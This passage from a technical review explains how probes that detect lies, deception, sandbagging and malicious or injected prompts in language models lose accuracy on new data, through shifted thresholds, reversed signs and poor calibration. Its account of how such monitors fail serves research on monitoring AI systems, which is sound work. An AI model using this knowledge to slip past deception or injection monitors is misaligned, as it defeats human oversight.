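Like AUROC, balanced accuracy does not show how many false alarms to expect. With a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and one lie in a thousand replies, the probe from the running example flags about 190 replies for each lie it finds. Balanced accuracy is also imprecise when there are few lies. With ten lies, its standard error for this probe is at least about 0.06.

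### Splitting the fall into two losses

To find out why accuracy fell, a researcher needs three measurements of balanced accuracy. One is on source data that the probe did not train on, at the threshold chosen on source data. Another is on target data at the same threshold, and the last is on target data at the best target threshold. Then

loss in separation = source accuracy − best target accuracy

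loss from the threshold = best target accuracy − target accuracy at the transferred threshold

The two losses add up to the total fall in accuracy. The loss from the threshold can't be negative if the researcher finds the best threshold on the same examples used to measure accuracy, because no other threshold does better on them. If the target data are easier than the source data, the loss in separation can be negative.

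The table applies this to the running example, where the scores have shifted, and to a second invented target, where the scores for honest examples and lies overlap. In the second target, the honest examples still average 0, but the lies average only 0.5. The standard deviation is 1 throughout.

| | Source | Shifted target | Overlapping target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of honest examples | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
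| Mean score of lies | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Lies caught at a threshold of 1 | 84% | 99% | 31% |
| Honest examples flagged at a threshold of 1 | 16% | 69% | 16% |
| Balanced accuracy at a threshold of 1 | 0.841 | 0.651 | 0.575 |
| Best threshold | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Balanced accuracy at the best threshold | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.599 |
| Loss in separation | | 0 | 0.24 |
| Loss from the threshold | | 0.19 | 0.02 |
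| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

On the shifted target, balanced accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.65, and moving the threshold to 2.5 restores it to 0.84. On the overlapping target, balanced accuracy falls further, to 0.575, and the best threshold raises it by only 0.02.

Nearly all the errors on the shifted target are false alarms, and most of the errors on the overlapping target are missed lies. So a large majority of errors in one direction does not prove that the threshold caused the drop in accuracy. A researcher also needs the accuracy at the best threshold, or at least the AUROC.

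If a paper gives only AUROC, it is still possible to estimate the best balanced accuracy. For normal scores with equal spread,

best balanced accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Without any assumption about the shape of the scores, there is a lower limit:

best balanced accuracy ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUROC)/2)

If a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on a target dataset, for example, some threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.90. If its measured balanced accuracy is only 0.70, at least 0.20 of the shortfall comes from the threshold.

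Lie detectors often lose much of their separation on new data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes on one type of lie at a time and tested them on others. AUROC averaged 0.99 on the type used for training and 0.67 on new types. If scores are normally distributed, the best possible balanced accuracies are about 0.95 and 0.62, so even the best threshold would misclassify more than a third of a balanced dataset of new types.

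More examples of the same type of lie don't seem to help. In that study, larger training sets lowered the AUROC of probes that read hidden activations by 0.015 to 0.028 on average when tested on new types, mostly once there were more than about 560 examples. The paper suggests that the extra data let a probe fit details specific to one type of lie. Eight numbers summarizing the model's output probabilities transferred comparatively well, perhaps because they depend less on the task. More variety in the training lies does help, as Ying and colleagues found.

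Ying and colleagues also found that the geometry of the probes predicts how well they will separate new data. They took a probe trained on one dataset, with weights w_A, and a probe trained on the target dataset, with weights w_B, and computed

w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. It accounted for 98% of the variance in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine of the angle between the weights. Since adding a constant to all of a probe's scores leaves a correlation unchanged, the measure contains no information about the loss from the threshold. It also requires a probe trained on the target data, so it explains a loss better than it warns of one.

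Sometimes a probe's direction still works for part of the target data only. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) analyzes the case in which a share α of the examples carry the signal, while the scores of the rest center midway between the two classes. If the class means of the examples with the signal are s standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

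With s = 2, as in the running example, and α = ½, AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.74. AUROC could fall by the same amount if the probe had become weaker on every example, so it helps to check each kind of lie separately.

A probe for video models shows the opposite pattern, though less clearly than it first appears. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trains the probe to predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an external benchmark, the probe gave a probability above 0.9 to 3,093 of 3,913 cases, although positive cases were much rarer there. In seven tests with base rates of 13% to 29%, accuracy at the old threshold averaged 0.23 below accuracy at the best threshold. The paper concludes that the probe's ranking of cases transfers to new data but its threshold does not.

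The accuracy here appears to be plain accuracy, though, and at those base rates a rule that always answers "not yet" is right 71% to 87% of the time. Part of the gap may therefore come from just predicting the common class. AUROC in these tests was 0.65 to 0.76. With normally distributed scores, that means a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.61 to 0.69, so the classifier would have been mediocre even with a new threshold, although the old one was clearly wrong.

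The diagnosis can also be wrong when the target dataset mixes topics. Suppose half the target examples keep their source scores and the other half, on another topic, score 3 points higher. The best threshold for each topic gives a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on that topic. No single threshold suits both topics, so the best one for the mixture gives only about 0.68. The calculation would show a loss in separation of 0.16, even though the probe separates the classes within each topic as well as before. It should therefore be done separately for each dataset, and for each topic within a dataset if there are enough labels.

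### Why a new topic moves the scores

In the formula from Bürger and colleagues, such offsets come from the term w·μ, which depends only on the topic. To fit the formula, they get μ by averaging the activations for all of a topic's statements, true and false. They then use least squares to find two truth directions, g, which works for every statement, and h, which reverses for negated ones.

The two truth directions account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, so most of the differences between statements reflect other things, such as topic and wording. If w is even slightly aligned with the directions along which these vary, a change in topic or wording will shift the scores.

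Bürger and colleagues built a probe on this model, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It first finds the general truth direction, allowing each topic its own mean, and then a second direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. Finally, it reduces every activation to its positions along these two directions and fits a logistic regression to those pairs. The regression sets the bias, which can differ between affirmative and negated statements.

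They found that TTPD failed in two ways on topics absent from its training data. Sometimes the learned bias, which sets the threshold, was wrong for the new topic. TTPD misclassified about 200 of 1,496 statements about the locations of cities, and every error was a false statement classified as true. Yet the AUROC along its truth direction was 1.0, so some threshold would have separated the statements almost perfectly. If half the statements were false, balanced accuracy was about 0.87, and the 0.13 shortfall came entirely from the threshold. With higher scores meaning "more likely a lie", the scores for cities had moved down, whereas those in the running example moved up.

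On other topics the direction itself failed, because true and false statements overlapped along it. This happened for statements about where inventors lived, such as "Ernesto Blanco did not live in the U.S.", and probably for a varied set of scientific facts. The paper doesn't establish why. LLaMA3-8B may not know where some of these inventors lived, in which case no probe could recover the answer from its activations.

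Both failures also occurred on lies that the model told in role-play. Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B 26 scenarios, each in one version with a reason to lie and one without. In one, an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites is asked about bugs. They identified 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies by hand, then tested probes trained only on simple factual statements. TTPD classified 94% of these replies correctly and logistic regression 79%.

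TTPD's AUROC on these replies was about 1.00, so its direction separated them almost perfectly. It made about eight errors, six to eight of them missed lies, and a better threshold would have removed nearly all the errors. Logistic regression had an AUROC of about 0.86 and made about 22 errors, 16 on lies and 6 on truthful replies. The formula for normal scores gives a maximum balanced accuracy of about 0.78 at that AUROC, which is close to what logistic regression achieved. Its bias may have been slightly off, since most of its errors were on lies, but correcting it would have raised accuracy only slightly.

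Bürger and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because logistic regression fits the direction and the bias together, while TTPD fits the direction first. They conclude that learning the direction separately seems to improve generalization but makes a good bias harder to find.

The formula for the scores suggests a reason. Logistic regression trains on raw activations with a single bias, so it loses accuracy whenever w·μ differs between training topics. Training can reduce those differences by changing w, but w may then rely on details of the training topics. TTPD removes the topic means before fitting a direction, so differences in w·μ don't affect the fit, but that step also doesn't keep scores comparable across topics.

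The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. A difference-of-means probe, which also got its bias in a separate step, classified 90.5% of the role-play replies correctly, well above logistic regression. But on new topics in familiar sentence forms, logistic regression did slightly better than either probe with a separately set bias. The role-play test also used only 104 replies from one small model from 2024, and logistic regression's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across training runs. Ying and colleagues, among others, later studied other kinds of lies and found losses in separation too large for a better bias to repair. Where the probe's direction still separates the classes, recentring the scores on target data is one way to correct the offset.

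### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Splitting one collection of data at random into training and test sets hides both kinds of loss, because the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. Leave-one-dataset-out testing avoids this by training the probe on all the datasets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this with probes that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI assistant. The label here is "malicious" instead of "lie". The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and the main probe was a logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training.

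The best threshold, measured by F1, ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. With all the left-out predictions pooled, F1 was 0.848 at a threshold of 0.01 and 0.793 at 0.5. Part of the range in best thresholds comes from F1's dependence on the base rate, so not all of it reflects scores shifting between datasets. In BIPIA, one of the two datasets with a best threshold of 0.01, 95% of the prompts are malicious. Flagging every prompt there gives an F1 of 0.98, so a very low threshold is bound to score well, even though the probe could barely rank the prompts (AUROC 0.655).

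The other dataset with a threshold of 0.01, deepset, is better evidence of a shift. Only 37% of its prompts are malicious, so flagging everything gives an F1 of just 0.54. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 still lowered F1 by 8 points, so the scores were evidently too low.

A threshold can be far from the best one without reducing accuracy much. On the jayavibhav dataset, the best threshold was 0.73, but using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by less than one point. Accuracy on this dataset was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it hadn't. Almost all of this 25-point fall was therefore due to a loss in separation.

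*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a follow-up with 29 datasets, compared five types of probe at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The simplest was a linear probe that read a single token at the end of the user's message, and the others combined information from several tokens. Accuracy was above 99% with random splits, but when each dataset was left out in turn, the average weighted by dataset size ranged from 77.5% for the linear probe to 82.1% for the best of the others. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 67.6%, the share of all prompts that were benign.

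David and colleagues defend the fixed threshold by arguing that someone who installs a ready-made probe will have no labelled examples from the new setting. Choosing a threshold for each dataset would test the person adjusting the probe as well as the probe itself. This is a good reason to report accuracy at 0.5 as a forecast of performance in use, but not to report it alone, because it doesn't show what needs fixing.

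Their other results offer some clues. Average AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92, far below the 0.998 that the linear probe reached with random splits, so much of the loss came from weaker separation between the classes. The scores also shifted between datasets. One small neural network probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 within datasets but only 0.747 when the researchers pooled its predictions. They retrained the probe for each dataset, so some of that shift may come from the retraining rather than from the data.

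The most striking failures were on benign prompts involving software tools. On APIGen-MT, a collection of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools, all five probes were right less than 3% of the time. David and colleagues attribute this to drift in the scale of the scores. The dataset alone can't confirm that because it contains no malicious prompts, and computing an AUROC or a meaningful best threshold requires both classes. 22 of the 29 datasets have the same limitation.

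The linear probe's results on similar data suggest another possible cause. It caught every attack in InjecAgent, where the malicious instruction arrives through a tool, but correctly classified only 7.3% of the harmless tool requests in the xLAM dataset. It may have learned to treat tool use as a sign of malice. In that case, raising the threshold enough to classify the harmless requests correctly would also make the probe miss the attacks. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing a probe on harmful and harmless prompts in the same format.

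Rankings have also held up better than thresholded predictions outside language models. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) ran the same kind of test on classifiers of facial muscle movements, leaving out one dataset at a time and again using a threshold of 0.5. For the movement that raises the corners of the mouth, AUROC stayed above 0.92 on several left-out datasets, while F1 varied more. Some of that variation could come from differences in how often the movement occurs, since F1 would change with the base rate even if the scores within each class did not.

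### What "recovered accuracy" measures

A probe may separate the classes less well on the target data because those data are harder, rather than because the probe generalizes badly. Even a probe trained on the target data would then do worse than the original probe did on the source data. Comparing the transferred probe with one trained on the target data helps distinguish the two causes.

An early study on the forum LessWrong, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, took this approach with Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023. It used eight ways of finding a direction, 18 datasets and ten layers, which made about 1,500 probes. For each test dataset, the author trained probes with every method and layer on that dataset, chose the best on validation data, and recorded its accuracy on test data. The study calls this figure a "threshold", but it is a benchmark for accuracy and has nothing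 to do with a cut-off on the scores. Then

recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / benchmark accuracy

with values above 100% counted as 100%. Among probes on the middle and later layers, 36% recovered more than 80%. The best probe, a difference of means trained to recognize the topic of a text, averaged 92.8%.

These figures don't include any accuracy lost through a poorly placed threshold. For most datasets, the author counted a probe as correct on a question if it gave the right answer a higher truth score than the wrong one, so any offset shared by the two answers cancels out. For the two datasets that don't group answers this way, he used the best threshold on the ROC curve. In the running example, comparing random pairs of right and wrong answers would give 92% accuracy on both source and target data, although the transferred threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65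 on the target data.

Recovered accuracy also makes weak probes look better than they are, because it doesn't subtract chance. If a question has two possible answers and the benchmark is 60%, guessing at random "recovers" 83%. A commenter on the post raised this concern, and the author replied that the benchmarks he had checked seemed sensible, though he had not published them. With a benchmark of 95%, recovering 80% means an accuracy of 76%. Subtracting chance from both, much as Mallen and colleagues did with AUROC, gives

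(0.76 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) ≈ 0.58

so a probe that "recovers 80%" has kept only 58% of the improvement over guessing.

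## Fixing the sign of an unsupervised probe

The sign of a probe determines which end of its direction means "lie". A supervised method learns the sign from labelled training data, but an unsupervised method finds a direction without labels, so the user has to choose the sign afterwards. Even if the probe separates true answers from false ones perfectly, its accuracy will be 100% with one sign and 0% with the other.

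### How contrast-consistent search finds a direction

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) for questions that people can't label reliably and the model may answer falsely. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. A high CCS score means "true", not "lie". To detect a lie, a user compares the probe's answer with the model's.

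The user first turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). One of the two is true, but the user doesn't need to know which. The user then runs the model on both texts and records an activation vector for each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

These vectors differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the final word, the user normalises each half separately, subtracting the mean of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector and the mean of all the "No" vectors from each "No" vector:

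φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

This works best when "Yes" is the right answer about half the time, as in the balanced datasets that Burns and colleagues used. If "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, μ⁺ is mostly an average of true statements. Questions whose answer is "Yes" then lie nine times closer to zero along a truth direction than questions whose answer is "No", so noise pushes many more of the "Yes" questions to the wrong side.

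The probe is linear and ends in a sigmoid, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where θ is its list of weights. Training starts from random weights and minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises every pair in which neither probability is close to 0. Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest total loss.

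To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right:

p̃ = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 is 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the provisional answer is "Yes".

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this rule reduces to a simpler one. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), which means

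θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

The bias b and anything else that both halves share drop out. If a new topic raises the scores of both halves equally, the answers stay the same, so CCS avoids the threshold error that such a shift causes in an ordinary probe. CCS still needs normalisation means that suit the new data. Burns and colleagues normalised each dataset separately when they tested transfer, which requires a batch of target examples but no labels.

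### Why training leaves the sign open

Now replace every probability p with 1 − p. A linear probe can always do this by reversing the signs of θ and b, because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z). The consistency loss becomes

[(1 − p(x⁺)) − p(x⁻)]² = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

so it doesn't change. The confidence loss becomes min{1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}². If the pair is consistent, p(x⁻) equals 1 − p(x⁺), and the replacement only makes the two numbers trade places. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, and the confidence loss is 0.01 either way. But the provisional answer has changed from "Yes" to "No".

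Flipping a probe's sign can change the confidence loss when a pair is inconsistent, meaning its two probabilities don't sum to 1. For example, flipping turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the total loss from 0.05 to 0.02. This difference is unrelated to truth and arises because the confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the bias with a probe that must give every text the same probability. Its loss is lowest at 0.4, although symmetry would suggest 0.5. The paper corrects this by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which makes the loss always the same for both signs.

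Other unsupervised methods have the same ambiguity. Burns and colleagues also tried using the first principal component of the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), which is the axis along which they vary most. This was almost as accurate as CCS, at 70.1% compared with 71.2%, but it doesn't determine which end of the axis corresponds to "true". Clustering the differences yields two groups without labelling them. Because CCS starts from random weights, two runs on the same data can end with opposite signs, so anyone who averages scores across runs must align the signs first.

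### Ways to choose the sign

For simplicity, Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy for both signs on each test set and reported the higher one. Scored this way, CCS averaged 71.2% over ten datasets and five models, all from 2022 or earlier, while prompting the models directly averaged 67.2%. CCS was trained without labels, but choosing the sign this way requires the test labels, which a user with unlabelled data would not have.

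Choosing the better sign also inflates the accuracy of a useless probe. If a probe guesses at random on n questions and has accuracy A, the reported figure is the larger of A and 1 − A, which is 0.5 + |A − 0.5|. The standard deviation of A is 0.5/√n, and the average distance of a normal variable from its mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, so

average reported accuracy ≈ 0.5 + 0.4/√n

If the researcher reports the better of accuracy and 1 − accuracy, a useless probe averages 0.54 on 100 questions and 0.52 on 400, the size of most of Burns and colleagues' test sets. AUROC has a similar bias. With 50 true and 50 false examples, a useless probe averages about 0.55 if the researcher reports the better of AUROC and 1 − AUROC.

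In practice the bias can be much larger, because the formula assumes independent guesses. A random direction in activation space usually lines up partly with the truth or partly against it, so its accuracy might be 65% or 35% however large the test set is. Choosing the better sign makes it 65% in both cases. Fry and colleagues measured this on four sets of activations from older models, using five datasets. With the better sign chosen, random directions averaged 63.9%, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 86.7% for supervised probes. Without that choice, random directions would average 50%, because every direction is as likely as its opposite. CCS therefore beat a fair baseline by about 7 points, rather than the 21 points by which it beat 50%. On one of the models, GPT-Neo, random directions scored slightly higher than CCS (56.0% compared with 55.1%).

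More seriously, this rule hides sign reversals on new data. If a probe has the right sign on the source data but gets 20% of the target questions right, the rule gives it an accuracy of 80%. A table of transfer results produced this way cannot contain a value below 50%, so a reader can't tell whether the sign ever changed.

In their main tests of transfer from Alice's prompts to Bob's, Mallen and colleagues chose each CCS probe's sign using labelled source examples and kept that sign on the target data. They reversed the probe's weights if its AUROC on the source examples was below 0.5. (In practice they fitted a sigmoid to the scores, which occasionally picked the other sign.) They did the same for ten million random directions, so their baseline benefited from labels as much as the probes did. With this rule, a reversal on the target data shows up as an AUROC below 0.5.

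A researcher with labelled source data could train a supervised probe instead, and Mallen and colleagues' results favour doing so. In their transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, CCS recovered 54% of the gap in AUROC, compared with 75% for the best supervised method. CCS can also train on unlabelled target data, but when they tried this, it recovered only 15%. They had used the correct labels to choose the sign, so a wrong sign did not cause the poor result. CCS's remaining advantage is that it needs far fewer labels than a supervised probe, because it uses them only to choose between two signs.

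**A few target labels.** A user can label some target examples and pick the sign that gets most of them right. The risk of picking the wrong sign depends on how accurate the probe would be with the right one:

| Accuracy with the right sign | 11 labels | 25 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 2% |
| 70% | 8% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 11 labels, a 70%-accurate probe gets the wrong sign if it misclassifies six or more of the labelled answers, which happens about 8% of the time. Its accuracy is then 30%. The average accuracy is still 67%, but a user who deploys one probe gets either 70% or 30%.

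If the user already has a sign from source data, it makes sense to change it only on strong evidence. Suppose the user reverses the probe only if at least nine of the 11 labels disagree with it. They will then almost never reverse a 70%-accurate probe by mistake, but they will correct a probe that has the wrong sign, and is 30% accurate, only 31% of the time. Reducing both risks at once requires more labels.

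The labelled examples used to fix the sign must be kept out of the test set, and the examples needed depend on the type of probe. For CCS, one labelled question is informative about the sign whatever its answer, because each pair contains a true text and a false one. A probe that scores single replies needs examples of both lies and honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, a random sample of 11 replies has a 99% chance of containing no lies.

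In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe how to find the sign "in principle" without any labels. Suppose the probe puts statements x and x′ in different groups. If their truth values do differ, "x and x′" must be false and "x or x′" must be true. The user runs the probe on "x and x′", and the group it puts that sentence in is the false one.

This assumes that the model evaluates combined sentences and that the probe's direction works on them, even though they are new data for a probe that learned only from simple sentences. Bürger and colleagues found a polarity-sensitive direction, which shows that a change of grammatical form can reverse a direction. Errors in the grouping also weaken the evidence. If the probe is 70% accurate up to its sign, and half of the statements are true, "x and x′" is false about 79% of the time. If the probe is equally accurate on combined sentences, each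 one indicates the correct sign only about 62% of the time. Taking the majority result over many sentences could overcome random errors, but not a direction that reversed on every sentence containing "and".

The best rule for measuring transfer is to fix the probe's sign on source data and keep it unchanged on target data, because this uses only information a user would have before seeing any target labels. A separate sample of target labels can then show whether the sign is still correct.

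### When a supervised probe reverses

A supervised probe gets its sign from its training labels, but that sign may be wrong on other data. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on their dishonest-speaker dataset was supervised, and its AUROC was above 0.95 on held-out examples from that dataset but about 0.28 on ordinary truth data.

The labels partly explain this, because that dataset labels true statements as lies. A probe that detects only whether a statement is true must give true statements high scores to fit those labels. It then ranks examples backwards on ordinary data, where false statements should score high.

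The reversal is only partial, though. If the probe had learned only literal truth, its AUROC on ordinary statements should have been close to 0, since probes trained on ordinary truth separate those statements well. Ying and colleagues also tested ordinary truth probes on the dishonest-speaker data and got an AUROC of about 0.55, which is near chance rather than reversed. The probe seems to have learned a mixture of literal truth and something specific to the prompt.

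Rankings can also reverse when the label is supposed to mean "deceptive" in both datasets. In 2026, an informal replication of Apollo Research's work on deception probes used five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The models read replies written by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of producing deceptive replies themselves. The three datasets covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The researcher trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two.

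In this replication, each model's mean AUROC within a dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across datasets, the mean of the 30 results was 0.468, close to random guessing, but there was a strong reversal in one pairing of training and test data. The five probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, with standard errors of at most 0.016, so they consistently ranked honest replies above deceptive ones. The other 25 results averaged 0.52. Kumar's tests of deception probes also produced a cross-dataset AUROC as low as 0.147.

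### Why a flipped AUROC is misleading

Reversing the scores of those five probes gives AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, which would look like respectable transfer. Reversing only these five would raise the mean of all 30 results from 0.468 to 0.565. But a user who installs the role-play probe has no reason to reverse it, because its sign is correct on the data that came with it.

Suppose the scores are normal with equal spread in both classes, and the user sets the threshold so that 10% of honest replies exceed it. A probe with an AUROC of 0.84 would catch about 56% of the lies, while the probe as installed, with an AUROC of 0.157, would catch about 0.3%. Flagging 10% of replies at random would catch 10% of the lies. The installed probe is much worse than having no monitor, because reviewers would spend nearly all their time on honest replies and conclude that lies are rare.

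Reversing the probe permanently doesn't solve the problem either, because the AUROC of the role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B would fall from 0.94 to 0.06 on held-out role-play. A monitor used on both kinds of deception can't use a single sign for this direction. To choose the sign separately for each kind, the user must know which kind of deception a reply might contain and have some labelled examples of it.

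A researcher can still learn from the flipped value that the scores are related to the labels, whereas an AUROC of 0.5 would suggest that the ranking contained nothing useful. A paper can report this without misleading anyone by first giving the AUROC with the source sign, then noting that reversing the scores would raise it to 0.84.

A reversal does not necessarily mean that a model represents two kinds of deception in opposite ways. A follow-up by the same researcher examined which tokens the probe reads. The original probes used activations averaged over the whole reply, but role-play replies are free dialogue, while sandbagging replies answer multiple-choice questions in a fixed structure. The researcher therefore trained two probes on Llama-3.2-3B, one on whole-reply averages and the other on averages of only the last four tokens. Each probe scored 912 sandbagging replies, first as written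 and then with each reply replaced by a standard sentence that stated the chosen answer.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC on original replies | AUROC on standard sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original replies, the ranking was reversed with one choice of tokens and slightly better than chance with the other. Standardising the replies raised the AUROC of the whole-reply probe by 0.207 and lowered that of the last-four-token probe by 0.192. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), and still differed by 0.395 after the researcher corrected an error in how the training replies were assembled.

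The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The standard sentence removed the model's reasoning as well as the format, and earlier tests on other models suggested that removing only the formatting tags would not have repaired the ranking. In addition, the collection that a question came from predicts the label in the sandbagging data with an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe that reacts to the subject of the question could produce a strong reversal without detecting deception. The changes in AUROC did appear within each collection, but one collection had only 21 deceptive examples and the other had only 29 honest ones.

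Even so, the choice of tokens affects the sign. A sign fixed with one way of averaging may not hold with another, so a paper that reports an AUROC below 0.5 should state which tokens the probe averaged in training and in testing.

### What the right sign does not establish

If a CCS probe has the right sign and high accuracy, it is tempting to conclude that it has found what the model believes. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved that the CCS loss gives no grounds for this conclusion. Let h be any property that a question either has (h = 1) or lacks (h = 0), such as containing an even number of letters. Define a probe by

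p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. So the total loss is 0, and no probe, including one for truth, could have a lower loss. The averaged prediction p̃ equals h, so the probe outputs "Yes" for every question with an even number of letters.

A second theorem extends the sign ambiguity to individual questions. With the corrected confidence loss, replacing p by 1 − p for one question leaves that question's loss unchanged. Flipping any probe's answers to any subset of the questions therefore leaves the total loss unchanged, which gives 2ⁿ sets of answers with the same loss for n questions. Fixing the sign only decides between one of these sets and its opposite.

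These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can reverse every answer by changing the signs of θ and b, but there may be no linear probe that reverses an arbitrary selection of answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. What CCS learns in practice depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so they ran experiments to test whether it would learn truth rather than some other feature.

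"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested unsupervised methods on prompts about whether film reviews were positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to about 50%. The principal-component and clustering methods identified the added word instead. The results of CCS varied with its random starting weights, and in many runs it identified the word with 100% accuracy.

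In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the methods may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the proposed answer. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Supervised logistic regression worked well throughout, so the activations did contain the right answers.

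Another experiment shows that a probe can have the right sign on some of the data and the wrong sign on the rest. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about any text whose topic is a company. Half of the test texts were about companies. A probe that predicts Alice's answers is wrong on the company texts and right on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 50% with either sign. Farquhar and colleagues therefore chose the sign using only the texts on other topics. Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on the other topics. A user who checked the sign only on labelled examples about animals and films would have missed this error.

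Adding more logical rules to the loss would exclude a feature such as "Banana", but might not exclude a character's beliefs, which can be just as consistent as the model's own. The conjunction method has the same weakness, because if Alice believes x and rejects x′, she also rejects "x and x′". The method would therefore correctly find the sign of a probe for Alice's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future unsupervised methods too, though their experiments cover only existing ones. They suggest inserting a known distraction into the prompts and measuring how well the probe predicts it, alongside the probe's accuracy on the truth.

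## Measuring the calibration of a probe's probabilities

A probe can have the right sign, a good ranking and a well-placed threshold and still give misleading probabilities. It is calibrated if 80% of the examples it gives an 80% probability of being lies are lies, and the same holds for every other probability. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, stress that calibration is specific to a data distribution, so a probe calibrated on source data may be badly calibrated on target data.

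### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Suppose a probe gives ten replies, five of them lies, one of three probabilities:

| Stated probability of a lie | Replies | Lies | Observed share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the stated probability. A calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points are above the diagonal at 10% and below it at 60% and 90%, so the probe is overconfident, meaning its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1.

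Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. We sort the examples into bins by stated probability, take the gap between the observed share of lies and the average stated probability in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) · |observed share in bin k − average stated probability in bin k|

For the table, this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.14.

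A probe's ECE can be poor even when its AUROC is competitive. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the confidence a forecasting model states in words. Their AUROCs were almost identical (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe had an ECE of 0.044 and the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. On questions from two other sources, the probe's ECE rose to 0.064 and 0.140.

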